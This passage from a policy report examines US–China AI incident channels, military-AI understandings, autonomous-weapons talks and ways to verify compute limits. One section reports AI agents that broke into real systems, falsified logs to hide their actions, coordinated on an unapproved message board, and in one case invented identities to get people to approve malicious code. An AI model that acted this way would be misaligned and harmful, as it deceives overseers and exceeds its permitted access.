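The two governments can't simply copy the 1963 hotline, because an AI company may know about an escaped agent days before its government does, whereas a head of state usually knows what his own navy is doing. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on, and would probably need technical staff for the job.

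Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the threshold to be serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should learn quickly of any incident that affects the systems that control nuclear weapons.

A warning helps only if the other side believes it. Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese power station's computers. If Washington explains at once that the agents escaped from a test, Beijing may decide not to retaliate. But a government that had ordered the attack could offer the same excuse. Washington's explanation would be easier to believe if it had previously reported incidents it could have hidden, but building that record takes time. Detailed reports would be more convincing, but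 they could expose a company's secrets or a victim's weaknesses. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect such information.

Both sides also have to keep using the channel when relations are bad. If one side closes it in anger, it may be unavailable in the crisis it is meant for. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) argues that the two countries can sustain talks on shared risks if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something. It takes as its model the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. But China cancelled those meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence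 minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and joined Vladimir Putin that day in declaring that a nuclear war must never be fought. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed on military AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions".

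VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries the Chinese account, in which Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control and guard against its safety risks. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no limits on weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The public evidence for a military agreement therefore comes from one American official's description of a private conversation.

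Bessent's wording also allows very different practices. A rule about "any" military decision would cover a single drone strike, while one about "major" actions might only require a commander to approve an operation in which machines then pick every target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covered much less, but it was clearer and both governments put it in writing.

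### Trump and Xi on slowing down

After Dario Amodei and the heads of other AI companies called for slower development in September, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said the country led China by at least a year and that he didn't want to share its technology because a leader has no reason to. KPBS reports that he had earlier called the campaign for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could help China move ahead.

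Trump estimates a longer American lead than ChinaTalk, which puts it at six or seven months, or Raschka, who puts it at three. If he is wrong, he may be refusing a bargain because he overrates his country's position. Dulles was reluctant to bargain in 1955 for a similar reason.

Beijing's view of a slowdown is harder to establish. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". But the essay also defended the chip controls, so his reply doesn't show how Beijing would respond to a slowdown on equal terms.

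Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi instead said publicly that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. A government could say this whether it planned to slow down or to race while promising to be careful.

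Trump sounded more cooperative in November. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together, but told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports. On 20 November he suggested the United States and China could create safeguards together, then added, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

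These positions conflict less than they appear to. A country can report accidents and share safety tests while keeping most of its lead, but a limit on how capable AI may become would require the leader to give up something it values. So far the two governments have agreed only to measures that leave the lead mostly intact.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be about as much as current relations allow, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. The economist Guo Shan told CNA that safety talks had probably become less likely after a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. Guo thinks Beijing sees American officials fighting each other and doesn't know whom to talk to.

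The two governments had scheduled another exchange on AI for November, but by early December neither appeared to have reported a session apart from the leaders' meeting or published working rules for the channel. Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

### Efforts beyond Washington and Beijing

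The UN General Assembly has created an Independent Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can assess evidence and the dialogue lets governments discuss it, but neither can compel them to act. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. This is only a request so far, but independent oversight would put the framework near the top of the ladder.

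Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, six countries (including France and Canada) and ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

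The Paris Call's one advantage over the US–China channel is that some of the companies that would learn of an incident first have promised to share alerts. But it can't calm a crisis between two governments that haven't joined it.

Washington and Beijing also disagree about which international forums should make rules for AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for a "just and equitable system" of global AI governance (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting*, 2026). He has also proposed a framework among developing countries. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI at all, Stan reports. The choice of forum matters to both governments because a forum's members help decide its rules. The two sides may therefore bargain for a long time before they get to the terms themselves, much as Fearon's model predicts.

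Greminger, who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, calls international efforts mostly disjointed and reactive. He still thinks a shared fear of catastrophe may be enough to get rivals to talk, and points out that states recently agreed on a UN convention against cybercrime. The US–China talks partly support this view, but it is less clear that fear will make the two rivals accept limits.

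### Autonomous weapons

Governments have come closest to writing international limits on AI in the talks on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves once a person switches them on. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what, when or where such a weapon will strike. A drone that a pilot steers and fires remotely isn't autonomous in this sense. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI, but AI can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

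The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the ban on blinding lasers. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Before its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, government experts had agreed on elements of a possible agreement but not on whether it should be legally binding.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules on killer robots soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal treaty negotiations, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal sessions, and that negotiators argued over a few words until after 4 a.m. on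 21 November.

Governments agreed to give the experts two more years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a treaty was still possible. Guterres had wanted states to finish one by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN resolution the month before, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Governments have moved from discussing possible rules to drafting them, but they have not yet accepted any limits.

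The American position in Geneva makes the Shenzhen understanding look weaker. Two days after Trump and Xi reportedly agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, the conference ended without the binding rules that Washington had opposed. The two positions are consistent if "involved" means that an officer approves an operation and the weapons then find their own targets. The Red Cross wants much stricter rules that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest.

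States banned blinding lasers before any army had put one into service, but autonomous functions are already appearing in weapons used in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. An army that expects its enemy to jam its drones' radio links also has a strong reason to want weapons that can attack without a human operator.

Some observers and former military officials think governments should prepare to negotiate outside the consensus process, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could restrain many countries and might put some pressure on those that didn't join. But as with the landmine treaty, several of the countries with the most powerful armies probably wouldn't join, and members might leave if they came to feel threatened.

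### Did the incidents of 2026 move governments?

AI agents broke into real computer systems several times in 2026. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal. During a safety exercise in July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. METR, which investigated, found that agents meant to work in isolation had been communicating on an unapproved message board. In August the public learned that an Anthropic model in a British security test had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code, as ChinaTechNews reports.

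Some evidence suggests that these incidents affected the US–China talks. In May, Bessent spoke of keeping models away from non-state groups. Before the September summit, according to Arab48, he said the two sides had discussed a way to communicate about both cyberattacks by non-state groups and agents that behave uncontrollably. Triolo thinks one likely reason to use the new channel would be an agent entering computer systems without permission, as happened at Hugging Face.

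But Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue in May, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported, so the agents' attack on Hugging Face two months later did not start the talks. By 21 July officials were planning to meet in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The incidents may have persuaded officials to add the channel, but the officials faced other pressures too. Company leaders were calling for regulation, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had publicly resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Without records of the officials' discussions, outsiders can't tell which of these mattered most.

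The incidents did not persuade Trump to slow AI down. He ruled out doing so about two months after the breach, and two months after that, American negotiators opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons. At most, the incidents helped move the two governments from talks to a promise to give notice. By contrast, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers had a working hotline and a partial test ban.

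Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research group, told VOA that AI mistakes will keep killing people until a catastrophic one forces everyone to reconsider. Liao wants governments to work out first how an AI error could start or prolong a war, because they still lack concrete scenarios. American and Chinese officials could do this in the dialogue they have already created, and neither side would have to slow down to take part.

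## Could a limit on AI be verified and enforced?

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would want to know that the other was complying and to have enough time to respond if the other stopped. Researchers have worked out in some detail how governments could make this possible, but nobody has yet built most of the equipment it would require.

### What a treaty could limit

A treaty could limit the compute used to train a model, the model's capabilities, the research behind it, or its uses. Compute is the easiest to observe because it requires expensive chips that fill large buildings and draw a lot of electricity.

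Governments care more about what a model can do than about how much compute went into training it, but capabilities are harder to limit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit capabilities. They propose limiting compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Rendall and colleagues point out that tests of finished models are often imprecise too.

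Of the AI activities a limit might cover, research leaves the fewest traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. No known technique could reliably find every group of chips that small.

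Whether outsiders can check how people use AI depends on where the AI runs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assesses which agreements states could verify. It assumes that AI methods will improve quickly and that armed forces will use AI for secret work.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
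|---|---|---|
| Share chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

Governments have therefore spent more than ten years negotiating over autonomous weapons, the item on this list that is hardest to verify.

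### How many chips a limit covers

Limits on training are based on how many arithmetic operations a training run performs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI. Four set a firm ceiling, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The lowest is in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause a catastrophe. The MIRI draft would have forbidden DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

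An H100 can perform up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the number format that the draft uses. Chips in a real training run spend some of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average half that speed. A single H100 would then reach the MIRI ceiling in

10²⁴ ÷ (0.5 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2 × 10⁹ seconds,

or about 64 years. A thousand of them, which cost about $30 million in 2025, would take 23 days. Newer chips are faster, so the draft converts every chip into its equivalent in H100s.

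Now suppose that better methods allow a run of 10²³ operations to produce a model as capable as one that used to take 10²⁴.

| Number of H100s | Lowest ceiling (10²⁴) | After a tenfold cut (10²³) | Highest ceiling (10²⁷) | After a tenfold cut (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 5 months | 4,000 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 2 days | 64 years | 6 years |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 6 hours | 6 years | 8 months |
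| 100,000 | 6 hours | 34 minutes | 8 months | 23 days |

The MIRI draft treaty would leave groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored because they would need about four years to reach its limit on training compute. At the pace of the past decade, better methods cut the compute needed to train an equally capable model tenfold in a little over two years. The same 16 chips could then train that model in five months. To make that take four years again, the treaty would have to monitor anyone who owned two chips.

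A high limit on training computation is easier to enforce at first, because only very large data centres could exceed 10²⁷ operations within a year. But it allows far more capable models than a low limit would, and if the computation needed to train an equally capable model fell tenfold, a data centre with 10,000 chips could do it in eight months.

### Ways to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large AI projects. Three use technology (features inside the chips, devices that monitor the network, and sensors that measure things like power use), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies). A state that wanted to cheat would have to get past all six. The technical methods are much less ready than the human ones.

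| Method | What exists | What is missing | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips | A few manufacturers that inspectors could watch | A shared register and access to every factory | Koopmanschap and Barten see no technical obstacle now |
| Finding existing chips | Satellites and company records | A reliable way to find smaller sites | The MIRI draft gives states 120 days to declare their chips |
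| Monitoring devices outside the chips | Ordinary network technology and early experiments | Secure designs and a neutral data centre | Harack and colleagues expect months for the devices and a few years for a full system |
| New security features inside chips | "Confidential computing" on some leading chips | Designs that rivals can trust | Several years, according to Harack and colleagues |
| Inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence | Long experience in other fields | Legal powers and protection for informants | Relatively little preparation, according to Baker and colleagues |

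### Counting the chips

New chips are the easiest to count because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the memory. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre. If tracking broke down, governments could halt production. An agreement with China would also have to cover Chinese chip factories.

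The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended checking the location of advanced chips, which would be one part of such a system. TrendForce's *Trump's AI Action Plan Launches* (2025) reports that the plan left important details open.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, but it identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

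Satellites can help find large data centres. In one test, a program examining satellite images recognised every data centre that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better than this test, which one researcher ran with public images. Still, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could exceed the lowest ceiling in about two days, so satellites alone could not enforce it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) therefore recommends tracking chips instead of searching for data centres.

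### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who have found a data centre still need to know whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Its owner won't want to show a rival government the model, the code or the customers' data. Harack and colleagues propose a way to check the work without revealing it:

1. The owner declares what the chips have been doing.
2. Devices on the network record a "cryptographic commitment", a short code that they calculate from the data passing through. The code doesn't reveal the data, but it lets anyone who later receives the data confirm that the owner hasn't changed it.
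3. The owner sends the data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
4. Computers there compare the data with the commitments, run tests that each side has prepared and release only the results.

The rival would learn whether the work obeyed the rules but not how the model was made. If the system worked, it would greatly reduce the conflict between inspection and security that has stopped many arms agreements.

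Some leading chips can already produce such commitments themselves. Confidential computing, a feature that companies use to protect their data from the owner of a rented machine, lets a chip prove what it ran while keeping the contents hidden. Adding new features would be slow, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and make enough to replace a large share of those in use. The two governments would also struggle to trust the new chips, since nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Older factories can make the devices that sit outside the chips, and both sides can check those more easily.

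In 2026 researchers were still developing the tools to verify a limit on AI. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposed a way to record all the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip draws as evidence of whether it is training a model, running one or doing other work. A wider survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), found that most of the methods best suited to a treaty still needed research, while the methods ready for use had limited value for a treaty. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

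### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

Human methods of verification have long histories. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. But no member has ever used this right, so nobody knows whether a great power would comply.

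The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects with their help, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests adapting this scheme to AI and offering asylum to informants and their families. Its success would depend on how many people knew about a secret project and how loyal they were. The Soviet germ weapons programme hid its true size for years despite its huge staff, and a similar delay would be far too long for AI.

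Governments would also use their own intelligence agencies to check compliance. The nuclear treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to watch the other with satellites and other technical means, and forbade interfering with this monitoring.

Enforcing a limit on research would depend mostly on monitoring people, because the experiments need so few chips. Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including interviews, resident auditors and AI systems that read a company's code and report only possible violations. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to improve frontier AI, which is few enough to make monitoring them conceivable. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. But AI systems may soon do most of this research. They are easier to copy and harder to find than scientists, although monitoring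 them closely raises fewer objections about rights.

### Two proposed treaties

The MIRI draft would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers could show it was safe, which might take decades. In July 2026 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published a less restrictive proposal called Plan A in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. It describes a future in which the United States and China cooperate to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

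| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | No training above 10²⁴ operations, and a ban on some research | A deal in 2029 to avoid a race, then a pause from 2035 to 2040 at the level of top human experts |
| Verification | All groups of more than 16 H100s in monitored buildings | Declared chips, audited data centres and open research |
| Who decides | The United States and China by consensus, advised by a joint technical body | Each country regulates its own companies, and the others check |
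| If the deal fails | Sanctions and, in an emergency, limited attacks on facilities | Destruction of the computing capacity added since the deal |

Under the MIRI draft, anyone planning a training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations would have to hand over the code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run. The technical body could lower the thresholds as methods improved, and in an emergency its director could do so alone for 30 days.

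MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says an accused state would have five days to answer. If the council confirmed a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. But the council also approves short-notice inspections and acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each government gather its own intelligence and act on credible evidence.

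Plan A would not aim to catch every violation. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan relies on an estimate that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare. A secret project using the rest could not keep up with the open ones. But 1 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced chips is about 200,000, and if those were as fast as H100s, they could pass the MIRI ceiling in about three hours. Plan A might therefore stop a cheater from overtaking everyone else, but it couldn't guarantee that nobody would build a dangerous model. The MIRI draft's rules are much stricter because it aims to prevent even one such model.

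### Breakout and enforcement

Verification is meant to reveal secret cheating, but it can't stop a government from openly breaking a treaty. A state with 100,000 H100s in a monitored data centre could expel the inspectors and exceed the MIRI ceiling the same day. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues considered this, but their proposal keeps the chips so that people can keep using existing AI.

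Breakout may also become faster while everyone obeys the treaty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while their stocks of chips double every six months. One country starts six months behind and would at first need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Two years into the pause, its larger stock of chips would let it catch up in less than six months.

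As this period shrinks, the countries have to monitor each other more closely to deter cheating. Once it falls below about seven months, the monitoring costs more than at least one of them gains from the agreement.

| Case | How long the agreement is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 19 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 26 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 32 months |
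| Monitoring costs twice as much | It is never worth starting |

Plan A's pause would last 60 months, much longer than any of these. Gan chose the numbers for illustration, many of them from the AI Futures Project's own work, so they don't predict when a real agreement would fail. But any pause that let chips accumulate would face the same problem, so a treaty might also need to cap chip production. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such a cap.

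A state that wanted to leave legally would have to give notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the fastest expansion of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale centre would take 12 months. If a state gave four months' notice, its rivals might have time to rebuild only part of what they had given up. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the other members could make sure the departing state didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. A small country might submit to this, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China doing so.

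The draft permits cyber or military attacks on a forbidden project if other measures fail or in an emergency. The attacks would have to be limited and end when the project did. Attacking a nuclear power would carry the same risk of war as the threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

Plan A tries to reduce that risk by deciding in advance what each side could destroy. The United States might build new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that either could destroy the other's chips without attacking its homeland. Another option is to give each side a remote switch that disables the other's new chips. Both options would slow breakout, but each government would have to believe that its rival wouldn't use this power in an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

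### What would make states join

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to accept their treaty. The treaty would let both keep using their existing models, but it would stop the United States from extending its lead and China from catching up. Each would accept this only if it feared an uncontrolled AI, or a rival's victory, more than it valued its own chance of winning.

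Chip sales could make the bargain more attractive. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States now restricts chip sales to whole countries partly because it can't see how buyers use them. If it could verify their use, it might replace some bans with conditions. American companies would sell more, and China would get chips it badly wants in return for admitting inspectors. But the United States might still refuse if it feared that China would keep the chips and later leave the agreement.

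The MIRI draft's terms for other countries borrow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members could own large groups of AI chips and use them for permitted purposes under supervision. Countries that stayed out would lose access and might face sanctions. MIRI argues that a coalition could work without every country joining if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to rented computing.

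That coalition would need Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. China has tolerated that arrangement, although AI chips matter more to the balance of power than Taiwan's reactors do.

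MIRI expects governments to start with smaller steps. The US and China could promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, start tracking their own chips and tell each other about major training runs. They could test verification methods together before negotiating limits. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to prepare for international coordination on the pace of automated AI research. The American think tank IFP recommends using the existing dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Preparing these measures would be easier to accept than a limit, because neither country would have to slow down while engineers tested the equipment.

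### Intrusion, cost and surveillance

A limit on AI would have a large gap if it exempted secret military data centres, but covering them would bring a rival's inspectors close to military secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI chips away from other sensitive equipment and delaying some checks until the information they reveal is less useful to an enemy. They think armed forces might also use data centres in sealed containers, which inspectors could examine before the owner moved them to a secret location. Governments would still have to trust their most sensitive data to a neutral data centre, and nobody has shown that such a place could resist the best intelligence agencies.

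Verification equipment would be fairly cheap. Plan A's supporters estimate that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. The losses from delay could be much larger if better AI would have brought new medicines or faster growth. The MIRI draft allows narrow systems for uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, but general models would stop improving. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction justifies this halt. People who think the risk is much smaller have good reason to prefer a shorter pause or a higher limit.

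Governments could also abuse the power to monitor computing. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and would require several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips themselves. The MIRI draft reaches much further. Its threshold of 16 H100s is about the size of a well-funded university laboratory's computer cluster, and it would have governments keep track of individual researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. This argument is strong if superintelligence is near, but otherwise people would live under surveillance for a long time with little protection in return.

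Software progress is the most serious technical problem, partly because it can come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, as much as roughly two years of ordinary progress would have. This is why the MIRI draft restricts research even though research is hard to observe.

Two things would make forbidden research easier to detect. First, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to find out which are useful. Second, the draft agreement would require medium-sized training runs to use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar method could reveal that someone had done forbidden research. Neither covers a completely new approach that needs few chips, and Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement might not survive one. A compute limit would therefore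 be most useful if it started while dangerous systems still needed data centres too large to overlook.
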